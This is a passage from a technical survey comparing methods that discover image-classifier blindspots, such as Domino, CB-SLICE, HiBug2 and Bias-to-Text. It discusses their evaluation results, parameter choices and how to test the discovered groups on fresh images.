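Many trees together are more flexible than one, because their overlapping boxes can approximate almost any shape. Kim and colleagues used trees of up to five levels to audit a network that predicts people's incomes from tabular data. After 50 rounds, the error rate had fallen from 19.3% to 14.7%, but an auditor could hardly read 50 such trees.

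Multiaccuracy returns a corrected classifier rather than a list of groups, but an auditor can look at the images with the largest scores. On the balanced face dataset, the three highest-scoring images in the first round all showed women, and the lowest-scoring ones showed men in suits. In the second round, the highest-scoring images all showed dark-skinned women. These few examples are encouraging, but they are limited evidence. The scores are harder to interpret because even a perfect prediction has a target of 1 or −1.

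Eyuboglu and colleagues' comparison on CLIP features is better evidence on whether Multiaccuracy can find known groups. On rare and noisy-label slices of photographs, Multiaccuracy did no better than GEORGE, so its precision-at-10 was at most about half of Domino's.

### One direction of difficulty per class

Jain and colleagues designed their method to describe failures. For each class, they label every held-out image with c = 1 if the classifier is right and c = −1 if it is wrong. They then fit a linear support vector machine (SVM) to the images' CLIP vectors by minimising

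½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(w · zᵢ + b)).

Minimising the first term widens the gap between the two groups, the second term penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The vector w points from the difficult images towards the easy ones. An image's score, w · z + b, measures how far it lies in that direction, and the images with the lowest scores are most like the classifier's mistakes.

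CLIP features worked best in their tests. Features from another network trained on ImageNet were only slightly worse, but with the classifier's own features the SVM mostly reproduced the classifier's confidence. In a two-class network, the final layer is itself a linear rule. Among images with the same label, it puts the correct predictions on one side of its boundary and the mistakes on the other. An SVM trained on the same features can therefore separate them perfectly by copying the final layer, in which case the auditor learns nothing new.

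Jain and colleagues measure how consistent the mistakes are by fitting the SVM to half of the images and testing it on the other half. Their score averages the SVM's accuracy on images the classifier got right and its accuracy on images the classifier got wrong, so guessing gives 50%. The score rose when they made a planted weakness more severe. But a low score doesn't rule out a blindspot, because a small blindspot or two opposite ones could produce it.

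In their main test, a classifier had to tell old faces from young ones. Its training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The two disadvantaged groups, old women and young men, made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the SVMs marked as mistakes. Choosing the images on which the classifier was least confident was a less effective way to pick out these groups. The SVMs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to a set with equal numbers of all four groups, but the SVMs still picked out the disadvantaged groups when this set was as unbalanced as the training data.

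The SVM also outperformed Domino, but Jain and colleagues limited Domino to two clusters, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues used 25. The result is therefore weak evidence that a linear rule is better than a mixture.

The direction can also provide a caption. Let r be the CLIP vector of a general phrase, such as "a photo of a cat", and c the vector of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". The method scores the normalised difference,

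(c − r) / ‖c − r‖,

with the SVM and chooses the phrase with the lowest score. To test this, the researchers took 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses, and removed 75% of one subclass from the training data. With the five subclass names as candidates, the correct name came first for 80% of the classes, against 20% by chance. They had removed the subclass that an earlier classifier found hardest, which probably made the weakness easier to detect.

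A caption describes a direction, so it may not fit the images. For the class "old", the three phrases most associated with mistakes all described "a young woman". The auditor has to interpret this as something like "old women, especially those who look young".

Results on chest X-rays were weaker. Among images without effusion (fluid around the lungs), 38% were taken from the front, as is common for patients too ill to stand. These images made up 55% of the classifier's mistakes and 60% of the images the SVM marked. The pattern is plausible, but the share of such images was only slightly higher in the SVM's group than among the mistakes.

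Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a class may have several important failure modes and that their method identifies only the most prominent one. If a classifier fails on both white cats on grass and cats in cages, the best single direction may lie between the two groups, in which case the lowest-scoring images will be a mixture of both. Domino can return the two groups separately.

### How Barlow grows and reads its trees

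Barlow builds a separate tree for each class. For the class "purse", for example, Singla and colleagues study false negatives among all the images labelled "purse" and false positives among all the images that the classifier predicts to be "purse". They then grow a tree of at most three levels on the chosen group of images, using 20 features that Barlow selects. In their evaluation, a leaf counts as a useful failure description if it contains more than 20% of the group's errors and its error rate is more than ten percentage points above the group's.

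Ordinary measures of a tree's accuracy can fail to show that a leaf is useful. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of the images in a class and 45% of those in one leaf. A tree that predicts the majority outcome in each leaf will label every image in that leaf "right" and detect none of the errors. Singla and colleagues instead compute the average leaf error rate, weighting each leaf by its share of the errors. This is the expected error rate of the leaf containing a randomly chosen error.

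The table gives some of their findings for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using trees with a single split. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Class | What the leaf's images lack | Error rate in class | Error rate in leaf | Share of errors in leaf | Share of images in leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hog | Pinkish animal | 33% | 68% | 78% | 38% |
| Baseball | Stitch pattern | 11% | 30% | 97% | 34% |
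| Tiger cat | Close-up of the face | 50% | 88% | 45% | 25% |
| Monastery | Greenery | 39% | 63% | 35% | 22% |
| Purse | Buckle | 31% | 42% | 64% | 47% |

The baseball rule is very informative, because the classifier is wrong on less than 1% of the images outside the leaf. The purse rule is much less informative, because its leaf contains almost half of all purses and the classifier still gets 21% of the others wrong.

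In 43 of the 44 examples that Singla and colleagues tabulate, the leaf contains images in which a feature is weak or absent. The visualisation therefore shows the auditor what the difficult images lack, and the auditor has to look at a random sample of mistakes from the leaf to see what they contain. The rule is short, but the group it selects may be less coherent than a cluster, since purses without buckles, for example, may have nothing else in common.

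Singla and colleagues searched ImageNet's training set because it has about 1,300 images per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. Memorisation of the training images may therefore have affected these error rates.

Deeper trees describe more failures but are harder to read. Increasing the depth from one level to three raised the share of classes with a useful leaf from 60% to 90% for the ordinary classifier's false negatives, and from 21% to 65% for its false positives. Participants in the study with Microsoft practitioners saw two-level trees, and one noticed that a feature used for seat belts seemed to detect hair. Participants most often proposed collecting more data to fix the failures.

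### Is the tree at fault, or the robust features?

Plumb and colleagues conclude from Barlow's low scores and impure groups that axis-aligned trees are not a particularly promising hypothesis class. But they changed the representation only for Domino, so their experiments don't show how well a tree would perform with better features.

There is good reason to suspect that Barlow's features limited its performance on SpotCheck. If each feature recorded a single attribute of the drawings, every blindspot would be a box in feature space, the shape a decision tree fits best. But Barlow's features come from a network trained on photographs and may mix several attributes. Domino did better on SpotCheck with the classifier's own features than with CLIP's, and Barlow might have too.

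But features can't easily explain Barlow's results on photographs. ImageNet has many classes of birds, so a robust network trained on it should be well suited to OpenImages, where every blindspot was a kind of bird. Barlow still came last by a wide margin. Its depth setting came from SpotCheck and may have been wrong for photographs, but the other methods' settings also came from SpotCheck and may have been wrong too.

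Barlow may also be at a disadvantage because it selects features by how well each one predicts errors on its own, and then builds its trees one split at a time. Any two SpotCheck blindspots have opposite values for at least two attributes, as with the orange striped and blue plain squares, so each of these attributes may look uninformative on its own. Plumb and colleagues also expect trees and linear models to have trouble with blindspots that form only a small cluster.

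The evidence is therefore against Barlow as a whole, and probably against how it grows trees, but it does not show whether boxes are a poor shape for blindspots. Two more runs on the same classifiers would help, one with Barlow's tree on the classifier's own features and one with Domino's mixture on the robust features. If the tree did well and the mixture did badly, the robust features would be the main problem.

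### When a simple rule is enough

Linear models and shallow decision trees have few parameters. With 512 features, a linear model has 513 parameters, and a three-level tree has at most seven tests, each with one feature and one threshold. A single Gaussian cluster with a diagonal covariance matrix has more than 1,000 parameters. Small models are quick to fit, and an auditor can check a shallow tree by hand.

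They also apply directly to new images, which MCSD can't do without training another network. Jain and colleagues used their SVMs to choose 100 extra training images for each of the 20 broad classes. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.2% with randomly chosen images, and accuracy on the rare subclasses rose more than it did with random or low-confidence images.

Linear directions remain in use. The difference between average vectors that LADDER computes, described earlier, is one that doesn't require fitting an SVM.

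An SVM on CLIP features is a sensible quick check when the auditor suspects one dominant shortcut in a class. If the SVM predicts held-out mistakes little better than chance, or the lowest-scoring images look mixed, a clustering method is the better next step. Barlow's trees are harder to recommend for photographs because the auditor first has to work out what each feature means. A shallow tree would be more useful if every feature already had a name, such as "chest drain" or "snow".

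## Predict membership from named concepts or written hypotheses

Domino finds a group first and looks for a name afterwards. Other methods start with a vocabulary of concepts and build the membership rule from it, so an auditor can read the rule directly. *HiBug2* calls the two orders "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice".

### Cluster the mistakes by the classifier's own concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier in two parts. The concept encoder uses the image to estimate the probability of each concept on a fixed list, such as "forest background" or "black bill". The label predictor computes the class from these estimates alone. An auditor can overwrite an estimate, for example by setting "forest background" to 1, and see how the prediction changes. Konforti and colleagues use such interventions in CB-SLICE, which searches only the images the classifier got wrong.

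CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that influence these wrong predictions most. Let ĉᵢ be the predicted probability of concept i, ŷ the predicted class probabilities, and ŷ(cᵢ = v) the class probabilities after setting the concept to v. The concept's score for an image is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) KL(ŷ(cᵢ = 0) ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ KL(ŷ(cᵢ = 1) ‖ ŷ),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the intervention moves the prediction. Suppose the model gives a land bird a 0.9 probability of being a water bird and "forest" a probability of 0.2. Setting "forest" to 1 lowers the 0.9 to 0.4, a divergence of 0.75. Setting it to 0 raises the 0.9 to 0.95, a divergence of 0.017. The score is 0.8 × 0.017 + 0.2 × 0.75 ≈ 0.16. A concept that the label predictor ignores scores zero. CB-SLICE averages the scores over each class's mistakes and, in the experiments, keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

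It then clusters the mistakes by the logits of these concepts, ln[ĉ / (1 − ĉ)], using a Gaussian mixture with diagonal covariance matrices. Two extra terms in the loss favour clusters whose images have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. A cluster should therefore contain one kind of confusion, such as small birds that the encoder classified as medium-sized. To compute the first term, someone has to supply true concept labels for the misclassified images.

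To explain a cluster, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and measures how much the images' cluster membership shifts. The concepts with the largest shifts become the cluster's keywords, and the auditor can see whether the encoder predicted each one correctly. CB-SLICE ranks the clusters by

(ρ / 2) × [M + (1 + S) / 2].

M is 1 if all the images received the same wrong label and falls as the wrong labels become more varied. S is the average cosine similarity between the images and the cluster's centre, and ρ lowers the score of very small clusters.

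The keywords can show which part of the model failed. On MNIST-Sum, where the network adds two digits, one cluster contained images in which the encoder misclassified the right-hand digit, a 3, as a 2. In another cluster, the encoder classified two ones correctly but the label predictor gave the wrong sum. In training, 90% of the pairs of ones were red, but the pairs in this cluster were not. Adding more varied threes to the training data might fix the first problem, and adding more pairs of ones in other colours might fix the second.

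The table gives precision-at-10 for concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained one after the other. In MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, and the blindspots are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The last column, calculated from the group sizes and accuracies in the paper, gives the average precision an auditor could expect from inspecting randomly chosen misclassified images in each affected class.

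| Dataset | GEORGE | Domino | CB-SLICE | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| CelebA | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.92 | – |
| MetaShift | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

As Konforti and colleagues suggest, CB-SLICE probably owes part of its lead to searching only the mistakes. On Waterbirds, the two blindspots make up 5% of the validation images but about 44% of the mistakes. On MNIST-Sum, randomly chosen mistakes do better than both GEORGE and Domino. CB-SLICE still beats randomly chosen mistakes by 0.2 to 0.3, and that gap is better evidence that clustering by concepts helps.

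However, the concept lists already included the concepts needed to describe the known failures. Konforti and colleagues added four backgrounds to the 112 bird concepts for Waterbirds and "red" to the digits for MNIST-Sum. The MetaShift list included "indoor" and "outdoor", and the CelebA list included blond hair. The results show that CB-SLICE can pick the right concepts from a list, but not that it can find a failure whose concept is missing from that list.

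CB-SLICE also works only with concept bottleneck models, and training one as a stand-in for an ordinary classifier can make the classifier's weaknesses look worse than they are. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network correctly classified 75% of water birds on land, while two concept bottleneck models managed 48% and 64%. For dogs indoors, the ordinary network was right 76% of the time and the concept bottleneck models 48% and 42%. Konforti and colleagues point out that developers can also build a concept bottleneck on top of an existing network.

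### Search combinations of tags

HiBug2 works with any classifier because a separate model, a version of GPT that accepts images, supplies the concepts. GPT proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. It finds some by contrasting pairs of images and others by answering questions about what could make two classes hard to tell apart. Each attribute has a fixed list of tags, and GPT assigns one to every image. Tags were less consistent in the method's predecessor, HiBug, where those for age included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different groups.

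A group consists of all the images with a particular combination of tags. For example, a ResNet-18 tended to confuse white teddy bears that weren't holding anything with polar bears. The number of combinations grows quickly. With 30 attributes and four tags for each, there are 259,840 combinations of three tags.

Adding a tag can never make a group larger, so once "white and sitting" covers fewer than ten images, HiBug2 can skip every longer combination that contains it. With this and related shortcuts, searching combinations of four tags was about 510 times as fast as checking each one. HiBug2 then discards any combination on which the classifier does better than on the same combination with one tag removed.

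On five classes of bear, HiBug2 returned 1,086 groups on which the ResNet-18's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. These groups reflect fewer than 1,086 separate faults. Further training on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears raised the classifier's accuracy on that group from 50% to 87.5%. It also raised accuracy on weak groups that shared one of the two tags, from 84.0% to 86.2%, but lowered it on the other weak groups, from 82.9% to 79.1%. Some small groups may also look weak by chance. A classifier with an accuracy of 78% has about a 5% chance of getting five or fewer out of ten random images right.

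The groups were still useful for choosing new training data. Adding 500 images that matched the weakest groups raised the classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 83.2% using HiBug's groups and 81.7% using random images.

*HiBug2* argues that occasional tagging errors are unlikely to matter because a few wrongly tagged images rarely change a group's average. This is reasonable for common tags but not for rare ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a bear behind a fence, and the classifier is right on 40% of these and 90% of the others. The tagger finds all 20 but also wrongly tags 30 of the other 980, an error rate of about 3%. The classifier is then right on 8 + 27 = 35 of the 50 tagged images, or 70%. Its overall accuracy is 89%, so the measured gap is 19 points when the true gap is 49, and HiBug2 would miss the blindspot.

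Konforti and colleagues gave HiBug2's search the true concept labels, so tagging errors could not affect the result, but its precision-at-10 was still only 0.20 to 0.60. They also searched all classes together, because searching each class separately produced groups too small to score. On Waterbirds, a rule could therefore require a forest but not directly a water bird, which probably lowered HiBug2's score.

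### Extract keywords from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, use a simpler source of concepts. (This is not the Kim who developed Multiaccuracy.) Their method, Bias-to-Text, runs a captioning model on the images in each class that the classifier got wrong and extracts up to 20 common keywords from the captions. It then scores each keyword a by

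s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct),

where sim is the average CLIP similarity between the keyword and the images in the class that the classifier got wrong or right. Among water birds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" −0.09, since "bird" fits both sets equally well. Among blond faces, "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" −1.63.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and a measure of accuracy on images that match the keyword, as evidence that the score reflects the severity of a weakness. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities measure how well CLIP similarity to the keyword separates correct predictions from mistakes, which almost guarantees a strong correlation.

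Bias-to-Text turns the keywords into phrases such as "a photo of a bird in the forest" and assigns each image to the group whose phrase is closest in CLIP's space. Kim and colleagues found that this identified blond men and water birds on land much better than Domino or Jain and colleagues' SVMs, but they limited Domino to two clusters per class. *GH-ESD* reports a higher precision-at-10 for Domino than for Bias-to-Text: 1.00 against 0.92 on Waterbirds, and 0.90 against 0.64 on CelebA.

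Bias-to-Text can also suggest failures that nobody planted. On ImageNet, the keyword "flower" pointed to ants that CLIP, used as a classifier, mistook for bees. The keyword "bee" pointed to images that were labelled "fly" but showed bees. In photographs of homes around the world, the keyword "cave" pointed to wardrobes that a classifier missed, many of them in dark rooms in low-income countries.

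The keywords depend partly on the captioning model. All five models that Kim and colleagues tried produced "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one produced "rainforest". They also warn that captioning models trained on web data may poorly describe unusual images, such as satellite photographs. The method needs little compute, and captioning 19,867 portraits took about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

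### Find words without looking at images

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) finds keywords using only the classifier. A language model fills in the blank in "a picture of a …", an image generator produces the matching image, and the classifier scores it. The search then adjusts the language model's input so that it picks words whose images the classifier assigns more confidently to a chosen class. This takes about ten minutes per class.

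For a Waterbirds classifier, the words for land birds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and the words for water birds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". None of these words names a bird, which strongly suggests that the classifier relies on the background. For blond hair, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

DEXTER averages the CLIP vectors of each class's words and compares every image with these averages. For example, it adds a land bird to the suspected blindspot if the photograph is closer to the water birds' words. This step needs images and their labels, but it doesn't use the classifier's mistakes. The method is therefore suited to shortcuts, where the words describe the features the classifier relies on for each class and the blindspot contains the images that don't match them. It would probably miss a rare subclass that the classifier has not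 learned.

Carnemolla and colleagues compare several methods by retraining a classifier to do well on its worst group, using the groups each method found. The table shows the resulting accuracy on the worst true group.

| Source of the groups | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| GEORGE | 54.9% | 76.2% |
| LADDER | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| Bias-to-Text | 90.4% | 90.7% |
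| DEXTER | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| True group labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |

The three methods that use language do about as well as the true labels, so these datasets are too easy to show which of the three is best. CLIP recognises the concepts "man" and "forest" well. The gap to GEORGE on CelebA is also misleading, because GEORGE reached 87.3% with BiT features in Sohoni and colleagues' experiments. The table measures how useful the groups are for retraining, not how easily a person could understand them.

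### Write hypotheses and test them

Tags can't easily express relationships. "Bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" apply both to a photograph of a bicycle behind a person and to one of a person behind a bicycle. *GH-ESD* therefore uses full sentences as hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It was designed for object detection and segmentation, not classification, so it evaluates individual objects and the regions around errors instead of whole images.

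A language model writes some hypotheses from a description of the task alone, drawing on general knowledge of what makes objects hard to detect. It writes others from captions of objects in the dataset. A vision-language model then answers whether each object fits each hypothesis. The method uses the model's raw scores for the two answers, z(yes) and z(no), to compute a matching score between 0 and 1:

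c = exp(z(yes)) / [exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no))].

GH-ESD checks whether errors become more common as the matching score rises, rather than simply keeping the hypotheses with high error rates, because a hypothesis that describes a real weakness should match the failures best. It sorts the objects with scores above 0.5 by score and fits a line to the errors within a sliding window. It keeps the hypothesis if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2. For example, if the error rate rises from 10% at a score of 0.6 to 40% at 0.9, the slope is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.

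Taking the steepest slope makes the test easy to pass by chance. If a window has five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector fails only on the last one, the slope is 20. The test can also miss a real weakness. If a detector fails on 60% of half-hidden bicycles whatever their matching score, the errors show no trend. A stricter version requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5. Its F1 was 0.78, against 0.77 for the original, and its performance remained stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses. This suggests that chance slopes did little harm on this benchmark.

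On the detection part of the GESD benchmark, GH-ESD still had higher precision-at-10 than HiBug2 (0.73 against 0.63) when HiBug2 used the same language model, so the language model doesn't explain the difference. The gap was larger for false alarms (0.64 against 0.51) than for missed objects (0.79 against 0.72). Hypotheses from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, and those from the captions alone scored 0.21. A language model that has never seen the dataset can therefore anticipate many common failures, and an auditor could ask it for a list of likely failures before running any discovery method.

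The advantage is less clear for image classification. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 1.00 on Waterbirds and CelebA, but so did ViG-FACTS, a version of a method that clusters images in CLIP's space. On the three settings of NICO++, the two methods differed by at most 0.04. Classification blindspots such as "water birds on land" can often be described by a class and one attribute, so full sentences add less.

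### Does the name match the cause?

A rule in words is easy to test. Given the rule "ants on flowers", an auditor can collect new photographs that match it and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. If a method returns a Gaussian cluster instead, the auditor first has to guess what the images have in common.

These methods can only find failures that their vocabulary can express. No caption will mention a camera's faint sensor pattern, for example. *GH-ESD* acknowledges that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete, and that rare failures may have too few examples to test. GESD, for instance, had too few cars behind trees to reach a conclusion.

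A name can also fit the images without explaining the mistakes. Konforti and colleagues object that captioning models and CLIP describe what is in the images, not how the classifier reached its decision, and that they can add their own social biases. For one group of misclassified women in CelebA, Bias-to-Text suggested the keyword "native" and Domino suggested "man". A concept bottleneck model computes every prediction from its concepts, so an auditor can change a concept and see whether the prediction changes.

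The main CB-SLICE example is a group of land birds over water that the model misclassified as water birds. Bias-to-Text and Domino explained such groups by the background, whereas CB-SLICE also identified errors in the encoder's predictions of the birds' size. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" are water birds, so the model is likely to misclassify a land bird that the encoder wrongly identifies as medium-sized. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds over water, so the background alone doesn't determine its prediction.

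The background may still cause the mistake, because the encoder estimates a bird's size from the whole image. Most medium-sized birds in the training data appear over water, so the encoder may have learned to treat water as a sign of medium size. Changing the size concept by hand shows that the label predictor relies on it, but not why the encoder got it wrong. Waterbirds images are made by pasting cut-out birds onto separate backgrounds, so one could test this directly by pasting the same bird onto land and checking whether the predicted size changes.

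## Set the parameters and check the groups returned

One badly chosen parameter value can make a discovery method fail. Plumb and colleagues tuned the main parameter of each method on 20 SpotCheck classifiers and left the others at their defaults. The table shows results for three of the methods.

| Method | Setting | Values | Discovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum total weight, as a share of the images | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 0.49, 0.88, 0.88, 0.48 |
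| Domino | γ, the influence of the label and prediction | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.48, 0.72, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Barlow | Maximum depth of the tree | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.43, 0.48 |

With the best settings, Spotlight beats Domino by 0.16, but with its smallest or largest minimum weight, it does about as badly as Domino at its worst.

The size of the blindspots probably explains why Spotlight does worst at the extremes. A SpotCheck blindspot with five features covers about 6% of the pictures with squares, and one with seven covers about 1.6%. A region that must hold 4% of the pictures is far too large for a seven-feature blindspot, so it has to include many pictures from outside the blindspot. If regions hold only 0.5%, it takes at least ten of them to cover 80% of a five-feature blindspot, and Spotlight could return only ten groups.

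By the same reasoning, a minimum of 2% should suit broad blindspots and 1% specific ones. The two settings perform equally well on average, but Plumb and colleagues found that they differ significantly in how well they find blindspots with five, six or seven features. A classifier can have blindspots of several sizes, so even a single audit may have no one best setting.

Barlow's sweep shows a conflict between finding blindspots and explaining them. A tree with three levels gives readable rules but finds almost nothing on SpotCheck. Even if each feature recorded exactly one attribute, three yes-or-no splits would narrow the pictures to an eighth of the set, and a five-feature blindspot would fill only half of that. Barlow does much better with 11 levels, but a rule can then have 11 conditions.

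### Choose settings without knowing the blindspots

An auditor can't tune a method this way without knowing the true blindspots, and a setting that works well on one set of classifiers may work less well on another. On the 100 classifiers of the main test, the tuned methods' discovery rates fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for Spotlight, from 0.72 to 0.64 for Domino and from 0.48 to 0.43 for Barlow. Some drop is normal, because the best of several noisy averages is often high partly by chance, and an average over 20 classifiers has a standard error of about 0.08 here.

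An auditor can adjust the setting by looking at the groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower Domino's γ when the groups seem incoherent and to raise it when the classifier does not underperform on them. This needs no extra data, but an auditor who keeps adjusting until a group looks convincing may settle on one that looks that way only by chance.

Konforti and colleagues chose the number of groups for Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and k-means by the silhouette score, which doesn't require known blindspots, trying 2 to 20 groups. The score doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes, so it is a questionable guide for methods meant to find them. For CB-SLICE, they suggest adding groups until the training loss stops improving. On MNIST-Sum, this happened at about five to ten groups, the same range in which precision-at-10 levelled off. This result is encouraging, but it comes from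 one dataset with two known blindspots.

It is safer to run several settings and keep all the groups. For Spotlight, the auditor can start from the smallest group worth fixing. If that is 1% of the images, runs with minimum weights of 1% and 4% would look for both small and large groups. With 1,000 images, however, 1% is only ten, which may be too few to reveal a concept.

An auditor who has some annotations can also induce blindspots of different sizes in copies of the classifier and check which settings recover them, though each copy needs its own training run. This test is more useful for choosing group sizes than for choosing the representation, because blindspots induced by flipping labels may be unusually visible in the classifier's own features. Tuning on the auditor's own kind of image is also better, since settings from SpotCheck may not suit photographs.

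Repeated runs show how much the output depends on chance. Konforti and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. On MNIST-Sum, with one of the concept bottleneck models, an average of 20% of the images in Domino's matched groups came from the true blindspots, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. HiBug2's scores did not vary at all, which suggests that the variation came from the discovery methods and not from retraining the classifier.

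To compare two runs, the auditor can take a group from each and divide the number of images they share by the number in at least one of them. Groups of 50 and 60 images with 44 in common score 44 / 66 ≈ 0.67. A group that reappears in most runs deserves attention first, but it may still combine two blindspots, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

### Two ranking rules can reverse the order

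The order of the groups matters because an auditor may read only the first few. Domino fits 25 clusters but returns only the highest-ranked ones. PlaneSpot ranks groups by the error rate times the number of errors, while Domino adds up the differences between the label and prediction frequencies.

If every image in a group has the label "animal", Domino's score is simply twice the error rate. Suppose a class has 2,000 images and 300 errors, and a method finds these three groups:

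| Group | Images | Errors | Error rate | PlaneSpot's score | Domino's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 100% | 6 | 2.0 |
| B | 60 | 36 | 60% | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 900 | 180 | 20% | 36 | 0.4 |

PlaneSpot's rule ranks C first and A last, and Domino's does the opposite. Neither ranks B first, although B is the most useful group. A has too few images to establish a pattern, and the six may have wrong labels. C is large but hardly a blindspot, because its error rate is 20%, only nine points higher than the 11% on the other 1,100 images.

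An auditor can avoid both problems by filtering the groups before sorting them. Removing groups with fewer than 20 images, and groups whose error rate is less than ten percentage points above that of the rest of the class, would leave only B. The limits are a matter of judgement, and tiny groups like A are still worth a quick look for labelling mistakes.

### How a group can miss its blindspot

Plumb and colleagues sorted the images in each blindspot that a method failed to cover into four categories. An image is "missing" if no returned group contains it. It is "partly covered" if its group belongs to its blindspot but the method did not return enough of that blindspot's images. It is "merged" if its group is made up mostly of images from two or more blindspots, and "impure" if its group has too many images from outside any blindspot.

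| Method | Missing | Partly covered | Merged | Impure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |

These figures describe only the failures, so they are consistent with PlaneSpot having the highest discovery rate of the four methods. When Spotlight fails, the auditor would often still see a pure sample of the blindspot, but when PlaneSpot fails, the auditor sees only mixtures.

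A group that merges two blindspots can still be useful. Suppose a group of 100 images has 45 from one blindspot and 45 from another. SpotCheck counts it as a false discovery because neither blindspot makes up 80% of the images, but the classifier fails on about 90 of them. An auditor who recognised both concepts would learn about two real weaknesses.

In a pilot for their user study, Johnson and colleagues let participants describe a group freely, and many described two concepts joined by "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. The researchers then changed the instructions to ask for a single concept. An auditor has no reason to stop at one concept and can write down two hypotheses and test each.

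When a group looks mixed, the auditor can also cluster its images again, separately from the rest, or find them on the two-dimensional map. In eight of ten classifiers, the blindspots that PlaneSpot merged were easy to tell apart on that map.

Separating blindspots also matters for repairs. Plumb and colleagues cite research showing that techniques that fix one blindspot often make the classifier worse on others, so a developer who knows about only one of two blindspots may make the other worse.

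### Why a group's error rate is too high

Even a pure group can exaggerate a weakness. In the earlier example, the classifier is right on 90% of zebras with people, but its accuracy on a group made up only of its mistakes is 0%. The figure can still be far too low when the group includes some correctly classified images. If there are 1,000 photographs of zebras with people, and a method returns 90 of the 100 mistakes along with 30 correctly classified images, accuracy on the group is 25%.

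The cause is a selection effect. The method chose the images partly because the classifier failed on them, and the auditor then uses the same images to measure how often the classifier fails.

Splitting the data helps the auditor measure each group's error rate fairly if the held-out images are assigned to groups by their representation alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit Domino on validation images and apply the fitted groups to separate test images. But Domino's full formula also uses each new image's label and prediction, so it again tends to separate missed zebras from recognised ones. With PlaneSpot, the auditor should leave out the confidence and use only the position on the map.

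### Test the description on fresh images

A split can correct the error rate, but it doesn't show whether the auditor has described the group correctly. Plumb and colleagues propose a test in which a person writes down the concept, and then someone collects new images that match it and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. Whoever collects the images must not know which ones the classifier gets right.

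The description has to be precise enough for another person to apply. For the hypothesis "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the picture, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.

The tench photographs described earlier show how many images such a test can need. The classifier recognised all 40 fish in people's hands but only 35 of the 40 underwater. If its accuracy were the same on both kinds, the five failures would be a random five of the 80 photographs. The chance that all five would be underwater is

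C(40, 5) / C(80, 5) ≈ 0.027,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. All five could equally have been among the held fish, so the two-sided p-value in Fisher's exact test is about 0.055. This just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If the same rates held for 80 photographs of each kind, the p-value would be about 0.001. The underwater blindspot is plausible, but 40 images of each kind are too few to settle the matter.

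Testing many groups requires a stricter significance threshold. With ten independent tests at 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% if the classifier has no blindspots. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.005 here, keeps that chance below 5%.

How the auditor finds the images also affects the result. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve images that matched a phrase, and tested a phrase that was just "a photo of" the class. The table shows their detector's recall on the 100 closest matches and on the whole class.

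| Class | 100 closest matches | Whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 88% | 76% |
| Train | 81% | 73% |
| Giraffe | 98% | 83% |
| Skis | 62% | 74% |
| Broccoli | 88% | 58% |

The researchers suspect that CLIP prefers clear, typical views, which are easier to recognise. If an auditor measured 70% accuracy on retrieved photographs of some kind of broccoli, that would look strong compared with the whole class but weak compared with the other retrieved photographs. The comparison images should therefore come from the same source and search procedure. For the final decision, images from the setting in which the classifier will work are better than either set, because web photographs may be easier or harder to classify.

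### How often people describe a weakness correctly

Johnson and colleagues used this kind of test in the user study mentioned earlier. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any blindspots. For each of the five classes in the table above, they took the four highest-ranked groups from each of Domino and PlaneSpot, and made four more by drawing the model's mistakes at random.

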